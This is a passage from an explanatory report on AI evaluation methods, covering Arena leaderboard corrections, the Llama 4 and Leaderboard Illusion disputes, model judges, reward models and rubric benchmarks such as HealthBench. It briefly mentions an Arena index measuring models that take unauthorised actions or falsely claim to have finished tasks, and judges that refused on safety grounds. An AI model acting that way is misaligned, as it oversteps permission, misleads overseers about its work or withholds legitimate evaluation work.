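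When the fit included these variables, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect. A later version added emoji and emotional tone, which a model classified from the chatbot's replies. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the coefficient for length was 0.238, and the next largest in magnitude was −0.043, for negative tone.

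Tone still mattered in direct comparisons. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. The classifier measured cheerfulness and encouragement, which need not involve flattery, though the result is often taken as evidence that voters reward flattery. Very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

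Style control can also remove differences in quality. Li and colleagues point out that a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better, so style control may attribute some of the improvement to length. They proposed randomised trials to separate the two effects. The problem may be worse for stories, because a user who asks for a long story has good reason to prefer the longer one. Style control also doesn't adjust for clichés or ornate prose, which matter more than bold type in fiction.

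Correcting the fit in this way has nonetheless become routine. Scale AI, which runs a rival public ranking, adjusts for length, formatting and how long answers take to load (*SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, 2025). In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles midway through. Voters in these battles favoured the model on the left, and they also favoured models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added two more variables to the fit to correct for these biases (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

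### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, and a version of its Maverick model immediately took second place on the Arena leaderboard. Users who tried Maverick found it less impressive. Meta had entered a different version from the one it released to the public, and described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality", according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

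LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public review. It said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The experimental version was among the models that fell when LMArena controlled for style and tone. LMArena added the public version to the site and tightened its rules. Nineteen months later, the public version ranked 237th for creative writing, below a version of GPT-4o from May 2024.

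### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticised the site more broadly in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysing records of about 2 million battles covering 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

The main criticism in "The Leaderboard Illusion" was that a few companies could test many versions of a model under code names and publish only the best. According to the paper, Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Every score includes some luck, so the highest of several will be too high on average, even if all the versions are identical.

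To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the advantage, and their estimates were large but inconsistent. In one passage they report about 50 points from testing 20 versions, and in another about 100 points from testing 10.

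Arena replied that the 17-point gap between the identical models was ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. It also said that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. When Arena simulated 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes, the gain was about 11 points.

A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. The December 2025 intervals imply a margin of error of about 11 or 12 points at 3,000 votes, or a standard error of about 6. The highest-scoring of 50 identical versions will typically score about 13 points too high, a little over two standard errors. New votes after release then reduce the error.

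Testing many versions gives a company an advantage beyond luck. The versions really differ, so testing more of them helps the company find the one that Arena's voters like most, and more votes don't remove this advantage. Arena considers it legitimate, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers identify their best model. That argument holds only if Arena's voters want what other users want, and Llama 4 is a reason to doubt that they do. Willison objected that Arena had avoided the main issue, that hiding the losing scores encourages companies to game the ranking and deprives the public of useful information.

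Singh and colleagues also argued that the site gave large companies more data. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7%. Arena answered that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. The paper lists fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and adding them to the open-weight models gives 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena agreed that it shows the best models more often and said this improves the experience for users.

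Access to Arena's data may help a company improve its score. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses a model as the judge instead of human voters. The researchers noted that the Arena-Hard and Arena rankings had a correlation of 98.6%, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for one trained on this kind of data. The experiment shows that such training helps with Arena-like prompts, but it doesn't show how many points the training would add on the site.

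Arena has adopted some of the proposed reforms. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before listing a model, and companies must keep the model available for 30 days (Arena, 2026). But it has not adopted the proposal to publish every private score. According to Arena's help pages, a code-named model joins the public ranking only if it meets the company's own criteria for release.

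### Self-selected voters

Arena's voters choose to visit the site and choose what to ask, so neither they nor their prompts are a random sample of chatbot users and their requests. In the early data, 77% of conversations were in English. Companies can sample this population very accurately and still learn little about groups such as novelists or people who role-play for hours.

Averaging also hides differences among voters. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) fitted separate rankings for 115 active Arena users and found that they differed greatly from the overall ranking. Some of this difference must be noise, since each person's votes are spread thinly over many models, and the Baidu example shows how uncertain a score based on 179 votes is. Even so, the overall leader may be a poor guide to what a particular user will prefer.

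Some voters also click without reading. Chiang and colleagues proposed comparing each user's votes with everyone else's on the same pairs of models, and since September 2025 Arena has removed votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. This filtering catches random or automated voting better than careful but biased voting.

### Arena as a business

Arena now earns its money from some of the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that uses human feedback to show businesses and model developers how models perform in practice (LMArena, 2026). Its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The research firm Sacra put total votes by then at 82 million. On 8 October Arena announced a further $200 million in investment at a valuation of $3.1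 billion, nearly double its January valuation, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove bias. Arena has released its ranking code, which lets outsiders check how it turns published votes into scores, but not which models the site chose to show or what the private tests found.

Arena also evaluates models by measures other than votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on tasks they carry out with tools, based on signs such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. In October it added an Alignment Index, which measures how often models take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task.

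These measures depend on their definitions as much as votes do. Arena originally scored steerability, or how well a model responds to correction, only by whether the model fixed a mistake after the user complained. A model that made no mistakes earned no credit, so in September 2026 Arena began scoring every turn it could judge. Its rules for detecting failed computer commands had also flagged some successful ones, and the next month Arena replaced the rules with a language model that judges each command.

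## Language models as judges

Arena's move from fixed rules to a language model for checking computer commands follows a wider trend. Since GPT-4 marked MT-Bench in 2023, researchers have routinely used model judges in place of human raters, mainly because they are cheaper. The story evaluation in the section on human raters needs 10,000 ratings, or about $6,250 in pay. At about 1,000 input tokens per rating, a model judge would read 10 million tokens. That would cost $1.50 with GPT-4o-mini and $50 with Claude Opus 4.6 at the April 2026 prices listed in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). The judge's output costs extra, especially if it reasons at length, but the total is still far below the cost of human raters.

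### Setting up a judge

A judge's prompt contains the original request, the output to assess, and instructions on what to look for and how to state the verdict. Some prompts add a rubric or a reference answer. The judge can score one output, choose the better of two, or rank several. As with human raters, scoring outputs one at a time takes the least work. Scoring 20 models on 100 prompts takes 2,000 calls to the judge, while comparing every pair of models takes 19,000, or 38,000 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Arena-Hard avoids most of these calls by comparing every model with one fixed baseline.

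Many prompts ask the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. A language model writes text in order, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Reasoning first doesn't always help. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off, and found an average accuracy of 52.5% with reasoning and 57.6% without.

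Judges can also give different verdicts on different runs, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but it can't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time.

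A panel of different models can remove some of those mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it is right only 80% of the time. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) argues that judges often agree because they prefer the same surface features, and that giving them the same rubric can artificially increase their agreement. A panel's agreement is therefore weak evidence that its verdicts are right. In 2024, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* noted that researchers had proposed many ways of improving judges but had hardly tested whether these methods worked.

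### Reward models

A reward model is a judge that developers train instead of prompting. They usually start with a language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the training loss is:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

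Here $r$ is the model's score. The logistic function $\sigma$, also used in Arena's style-control formula, turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that the person preferred $y_w$. This is the Bradley-Terry assumption applied to single answers instead of whole models. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal (a predicted probability of 0.5), 0.13 when the preferred answer is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 when it is 2 points behind. Training lowers the average loss, and the pairs the model gets most wrong have the strongest effect.

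As with Arena's scores, only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, and the scores must be for answers to the same prompt. If a poem scores 3.1 and an email scores 2.4, the scores don't show whether the poem is better or whether either is good enough to use.

Reward models are fast, and their scores don't depend on the wording of a judging prompt. But they produce scores without reasons, and changing their criteria requires new training data, while a prompted judge needs only new instructions. Reward models also learn the tastes of the people who supplied the preferences. If those people liked long answers, the model will score long answers higher.

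### Biases and how to measure them

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers measure it by showing the judge each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. They may report the flip rate, which is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes, or how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%. The latter can be zero even if the judge often flips, as long as it favours the first position on as many pairs as it favours the second. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work with flip rates between 25% and 50%. The usual remedy is to run both orders and either average the results or call a tie when they conflict. This stops a model from benefiting from its answer's position, but it doesn't show which answer was better when the verdicts conflict.

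Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. Norman and colleagues measured it as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and got less than 0.011 for all 21 of their judges, far below the effects reported in 2023 studies. But they used only one prompt template, and they caution against assuming that the problem is solved. The correlation is also an imperfect measure, since it would be positive for a judge that rightly preferred fuller answers. A cleaner test is to pad an answer with repetition and see whether the verdict changes.

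A judge shows style bias when headings, bold type or a confident tone affect its verdicts. Researchers can test for this by giving the judge the same content in two formats. They can reduce it by stripping the formatting before judging or by adding style variables to the statistical model that turns verdicts into ratings, as Arena does for human votes.

Some judges also prefer machine text. In the short-story study by Ismayilzada and colleagues, three judges from three companies all rated the models' stories as more creative than the human ones. One way to measure this bias is to have both the judge and human raters compare human text with machine text, and see how much more often the judge picks the machine text. The measured bias depends on the raters, because general readers and trained writers disagree about AI prose.

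A narrower version of this bias is a preference for text from the judge's own developer. To check for it, researchers compare the judge's errors on that developer's outputs with its errors on other companies' outputs. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports such a check on only 14 items, in which the judge was slightly stricter with its own developer's model. Using a judge from another company avoids this problem, but doesn't correct for preferences that models from every company share.

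### Reliability without validity

The largest of these tests is by Norman and colleagues, who collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges from nine providers. They used three benchmarks with human or other trusted labels. MT-Bench contains people's preferences between chatbot answers, JudgeBench has answers labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has pairs of one preferred and one rejected answer. The original RewardBench data put every preferred answer first, so Norman and colleagues randomised the order to prevent a judge that always chose the first answer from scoring 100%.

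Norman and colleagues tested reliability by running 16 of the judges several times on the same items. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most consistent, with a test-retest score of 0.992 out of 1 on MT-Bench. But its position bias was 0.192, meaning that it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time. If it never called a tie, its verdict must have depended on the order of the answers in at least 38% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash also combined high reliability (0.988) with position bias (0.125). Norman and colleagues say that a test-retest score is not enough on its own, because a judge that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score.

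The table gives the kappas for six of the judges on each benchmark, together with their position bias on MT-Bench, where 0 means none.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 0.083 |
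| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 0.192 |

A judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicts its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 finished in the top four on all three benchmarks. Newer models have improved much more at judging correctness than at predicting preferences. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench, but 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench.

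Norman and colleagues also emphasise what they call kappa deflation. On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with humans was 79% to 85%, but their kappas were 34 to 41 points lower. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third. Chance can't explain the whole gap, because at that rate 85% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78, not 0.49. Ties probably account for most of the rest, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie and the kappa apparently includes them. A kappa of 0.49 corresponds to about 66% agreement with ties included, which is the rate that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023.

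Two humans agreed on 63% of those MT-Bench pairs, so the 2026 judges may be close to the limit the labels allow. That would also explain why such different models scored so similarly there. It still makes sense to follow Norman and colleagues' advice to publish kappa, swap the order of answers, run the judge at least three times, and test it on both preferences and correctness. Their results may not apply to judges that reason first, because they turned off built-in reasoning in every model that had it.

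### Close contests, long documents and research proposals

Developers often use a judge to choose between two versions of a model that differ only slightly, but researchers usually validate judges on systems that differ a lot. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) tested judges on systems of similar ability and found that the judges' correlation with human judgements was low in every case. Similarly, GPT-4 had agreed with humans on MT-Bench least often, 70% of the time, when the models were evenly matched. Xu and colleagues also found that a judge comparing every system with one fixed reference model ranks systems well only within a certain range of ability, even if its overall correlation with human judgements is high.

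*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) discusses judges that label search results as relevant or irrelevant. A judge's labels can produce nearly the same ranking of search systems as human labels while disagreeing with many of them individually, because averages can hide errors. The paper proposes checking agreement on individual items as well as on the final ranking.

Long outputs are harder to judge. Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench, a set of research reports, scientific surveys, stories and other texts that average about 9,250 tokens, compared with fewer than 450 in earlier judge benchmarks. Eight judges, each with up to four kinds of prompt, agreed with the reference judgements 56% of the time on average. Choosing at random between two outputs would get 50%. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference answer in the prompt, reached 67%. The tests didn't include Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude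 Opus 4.6, the two strongest judges in the study by Norman and colleagues.

One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. A reply of about 12,000 tokens covered software settings at length but had only a few sentences on the orientation. Human raters gave it 5.87 and Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26. Length alone doesn't explain the failures, because the judges' accuracy fell as outputs got longer on only three of the six datasets, and some judges did better on longer stories.

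Swapping the order of two long outputs also reversed many judgements. GPT-4o-mini chose the same position both times in 79% of the creative-writing pairs, and GPT-5.2 did so in 56% of the medical-review pairs. For Kimi K2.6, the figures were 11% and 23%. Reference answers helped most when there was something definite to check. They raised average accuracy from 55% to 82% when the task was to decide whether the final answer of a long piece of reasoning was correct. Some judgements failed because the prompt was too long for the model or the model refused on safety grounds, and these counted as wrong.

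Expert opinion about research is another difficult case. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. On proposals for the same research question, researchers from different pairs at first agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements the rater was strongly confident in. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart, and limiting how often any proposal could appear, left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

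The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 came first and was the only model to score above the range that guessing would usually produce, though only narrowly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tasks.

Even Fable 5's lead may be partly luck. With only 92 pairs, the best of 19 models that were all guessing would probably score close to 60% too. There is some evidence of skill, because its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and no other model improved consistently with more time. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question behind it, although they were instructed not to.

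The benchmark doesn't show whether the researchers' preferences were right, because nobody carried out the proposals. The raters also had only about six minutes per proposal before discussion. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the raters nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The test covers only one part of research judgement, since choosing between proposals doesn't involve running experiments or interpreting their results.

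### Where model judges do well

Model judges work best when a reader can check why an answer is right or wrong. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.875, higher than nearly any agreement between human raters described so far in this report. On ordinary chatbot questions, model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other.

Judges are also more repeatable than people. The 16 judges that Norman and colleagues ran several times had an average test-retest score of 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench. Judges don't get tired, and developers can run the same one on every new model. Repeating a test a year later is harder, because companies sometimes update a hosted model without announcing it. An open-weight judge avoids this problem because anyone can keep a copy.

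A model judge that disagrees with human raters isn't necessarily wrong. In *AEGIX PULSE*, Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) tested their own company's system for writing social-media posts, using a model judge to score each of 480 outputs three times. The scores were fairly consistent. They were slightly higher when the system had more information about the brand and the task, but the differences were not statistically significant. A smaller human review didn't consistently find the same effects. However, the reviewers agreed poorly with each other, so it's unclear from the review whether the judge was mistaken.

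### Correcting a judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its average score, even though they can't tell which verdicts were wrong. Suppose a judge marks each answer as a pass or a fail. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad answers that it fails. If $\theta$ is the true share of good answers, the share that the judge passes is:

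$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula in 1978 for estimating a true rate from the results of an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The formula divides (pass rate + specificity − 1) by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers (a sensitivity of 0.9), fails 70% of bad ones (a specificity of 0.7), and passes 60% of answers overall. The true share of good answers is then (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. This matches the observed pass rate, because out of 100 answers the judge passes 45 of the 50 good ones and 15 of the 50 bad ones, which makes 60.

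This judge overstates the pass rate when the true rate is below 75% and understates it when the true rate is above 75%. It also shrinks the gaps between models, so a 10-point difference in true rates becomes a 6-point difference in the judge's pass rates. The order of two models stays the same as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both. But if its specificity is 0.6 for one model, perhaps because that model writes more fluently, a true rate of 50% will appear as 65%, and the model will seem 5 points better than an equally good one.

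To estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$, researchers need a calibration set, a small sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The raters should not see the judge's verdicts while labelling. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdicts, which may have biased the raters towards the judge's view.

Because the calibration set is small, the corrected score is less certain than the raw one looks. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their confidence interval, using the approximate variance

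$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers that the judge marked, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. In the example, with 1,000 judged answers, the usual interval around the raw score is 60% plus or minus 3 points, which excludes the true value. With 100 bad and 100 good answers in the calibration set, the corrected score is 50% plus or minus about 10 points.

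Labelling 200 randomly chosen answers by hand and ignoring the judge would give a narrower interval, about 7 points either way. The judge adds precision only if it is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true rate is 50%, both must exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition.

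The case for using a judge is stronger when the calibration set is reused. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that one set can serve many models if the judge makes the same errors on all of them. With 20 models, 200 labels would then be 10 per model. The same paper compares the formula with prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average score and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the calibration set. That method needs human labels on each model's own answers.

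Prediction-powered inference can give tighter estimates, but Lee and colleagues show that they are biased if the share of good answers differs between the calibration set and the test set. Suppose 75% of the answers in the example's calibration set are good. The judge's two kinds of error then cancel out, so the average difference is zero and the method leaves the wrong figure of 60% unchanged. The Rogan-Gladen formula still gives 50% because it uses separate error rates for good and bad answers.

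The formula needs $q_0 + q_1$ to be well above 1, so the judge must do much better than guessing. If both terms are 0.55, the denominator is 0.1, and a one-point error in the raw score becomes a ten-point error in the corrected one. Small calibration sets also make the correction unreliable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity for one catalogue from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

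The judge's error rates must also be the same in the calibration set and the test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On a calibration set of 164 labelled pairs, the model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs consisted of two human comments, but the calibration set had no such pairs, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the error rates carried over.

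The formula also treats the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. This assumption is reasonable for factual answers but harder to justify for creative writing, where labels from general readers and from trained writers could lead to very different corrected scores for the same stories.

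## Rubrics and checklists

A judge that gives a whole answer a single mark has to weigh everything about it at once. A rubric splits that decision into a list of criteria. The judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and a program combines the decisions into a score. A checklist is the simplest kind of rubric, with equally weighted yes-or-no questions. Small decisions are easier to make and check than an overall mark, but the score can reflect only the qualities on the list.

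### Building and scoring a rubric

Experts, a benchmark's designers, or a language model that has seen good and bad answers can write the criteria. A general rubric applies the same criteria to every prompt. It is easy to reuse, but its criteria tend to be vague because they have to fit every answer. A prompt-specific rubric can list exactly what a good answer to one question should contain, but each prompt needs a new one. Marking schemes for mathematical proofs, which a later section covers, are prompt-specific.

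Many rubrics give points for things an answer should do and take points away for things it should avoid. The score is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The denominator includes only the positive points, so a perfect answer scores 100%, and an answer that mostly collects penalties can score below zero.

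Suppose a prompt asks for a story of under 300 words in which a lighthouse keeper opens a letter meant for somebody else. A rubric might have five criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter changes what the keeper does | 8 | yes | yes |
| The ending follows from something earlier in the story | 6 | no | yes |
| The keeper has a distinct voice | 4 | yes | no |
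| The story has fewer than 300 words | 2 | yes | no |
| The story spells out its own moral | −5 | yes | no |
| Score | | 9/20 = 45% | 14/20 = 70% |

Story B wins easily, but only because of how the rubric assigns points. If each criterion counted for one point, with one point off for the moral, both stories would score 50%. If the rubric had no penalty, both would score 70%. Story B also breaks the word limit, the only requirement in the prompt that a program could check, but makes up the points on other criteria. A designer who considers the limit essential could require it before counting any other points. A memorable image of the sea would earn neither story any points, because the rubric doesn't mention one.

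### HealthBench

In 2025, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench, which scores replies against expert-written criteria. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop its 5,000 realistic health conversations. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues give two examples of the criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). A reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

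Each criterion is worth −10 to 10 points, and the formula above gives each conversation's score. The benchmark weights all conversations equally when it averages their scores, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, so a conversation with 40 criteria counts the same as one with three. Agnoli and colleagues scored 3,474 of the conversations, which had 41,180 criteria in total and a median of 12 each. Physicians wrote 85% of these criteria for one specific conversation each. The rest came from a set of 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share.

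GPT-4.1 grades each criterion in a separate request. The grading prompt, which *MEDIC* (2024) reproduces, requires a reply to meet every part of a criterion to get the points. However, the reply doesn't have to include examples introduced by words such as "for example". If a criterion requires the digestive side effects of iron supplements "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", a reply that mentions only cramps still passes.

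HealthBench measures the grader's agreement with physicians by macro-F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the criteria that both the grader and the physician marked as met, $FP$ those that only the grader did, and $FN$ those that only the physician did. The same calculation gives an F1 for "not met", and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Like kappa, it guards against lopsided verdicts. Physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always said "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44.

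As a grader, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 in HealthBench's own test. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 replies, it scored 0.707 and physicians scored 0.681 against one another, so the grader agrees with a physician about as well as a second physician does. But the physicians graded only the 34 consensus criteria, so this result doesn't validate the grader on the conversation-specific criteria that make up most of the score, though these are often more concrete and may be easier to grade.

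Disagreement among physicians limits how well any grader can do. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician verdicts and found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Differences in individual strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer conversations might reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of it.

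A newer test, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), compares its grader with the majority verdict of three senior physicians who had no part in writing the rubrics. This is a better reference than one physician's opinion, but the standard for passing was lenient. The grader could pass if its confidence interval included the physicians' average agreement, and a small sample, here 159 items, makes that interval wide.

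Rubrics can also show where an answer falls short. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden. The completeness score also reflects how much the physicians who wrote the criteria chose to include, and they were writing for chatbot conversations, not for summaries averaging 283 words.

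### Where judges and raters disagree

GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians on HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria about as well as physicians agree with one another, but model judges do worse on some rubrics that ask for a level on a scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks. Three of the judges were inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and two were "decision models", classifiers that give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation.

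Rao and Callison-Burch found that the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven test sets with ordered levels. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. On HelpSteer2, a set of ratings of chatbot replies, a group of four judges averaged 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the labels. Giving every reply the same level would have matched 60% of those labels, while the three language models matched between 39% and 55%.

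On six of the seven sets, the three language models and Jev, one of the decision models, all gave lower levels on average than the human raters. The difference was largest on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners. Human raters put 36.3% of the essay ratings in the top two levels, while none of these four judges put more than 4.2% there. Part of the difference came from rounding. Nearly half of the human averages fell midway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up, which added about 0.23 of a level to the labels.

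One possible explanation is that judges take a criterion literally, while raters know conventions that the text leaves out. For example, ELLIPSE's top grammar level describes the writing as native-like. A judge that reads this literally might deny that level to any essay with visible mistakes, while a trained rater might know that a few are acceptable.

Rao and Callison-Burch treat this explanation as exploratory. They inferred the conventions after looking at the judges' errors, and they gave the judges their own versions of the rubrics, while the human raters had used each benchmark's original instructions. Shared training data could also produce shared mistakes. The other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, is a counterexample. Given the same text as the other judges, one version of it matched 51.0% of the ELLIPSE labels, close to the 51.4% rate at which a human rater matched the other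 raters. It may have learned the conventions in training, but the researchers could not explain the result.

Using a stronger or a second judge did little to correct these errors. On the verdicts where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors 94.8% of the time. A better test of the literal-reading explanation would give the judges sample essays for each level and replace "native-like" with features a reader can observe. If unstated conventions are the problem, the judges' scores should then move closer to the raters'.

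### Measuring what criteria leave out

Adding a missing convention to a rubric is simple once someone has noticed it, but it is harder to determine how much of what people value in a text can be written down as criteria. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, published by Alexander Spangher and colleagues in October 2026, tries to measure this. Its dataset has 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements, divided into 42 tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour.

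The researchers collected decisions that people had already made, such as which papers a conference accepted, which stories won awards and which answers got the most votes, instead of asking people to rate the texts. These judgements are more natural than those of paid raters, but they are unevenly spread. About 219 million are reactions to news organisations' tweets, and 76 million are upvotes on jokes.

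For each task, Spangher and colleagues built three predictors of people's decisions. The first uses only programs, which can check things like a story's paragraph structure or whether code passes its tests. The second adds written criteria that a language model scores, such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning" for a story or "every inference warranted, no jumps" for a proof. The third, the full model, is a small language model trained directly on the texts and the decisions. They expect each predictor to capture at least as much as the one before, since a program is a special case of a written rule, and written rules can't contain more information than the examples they summarise.

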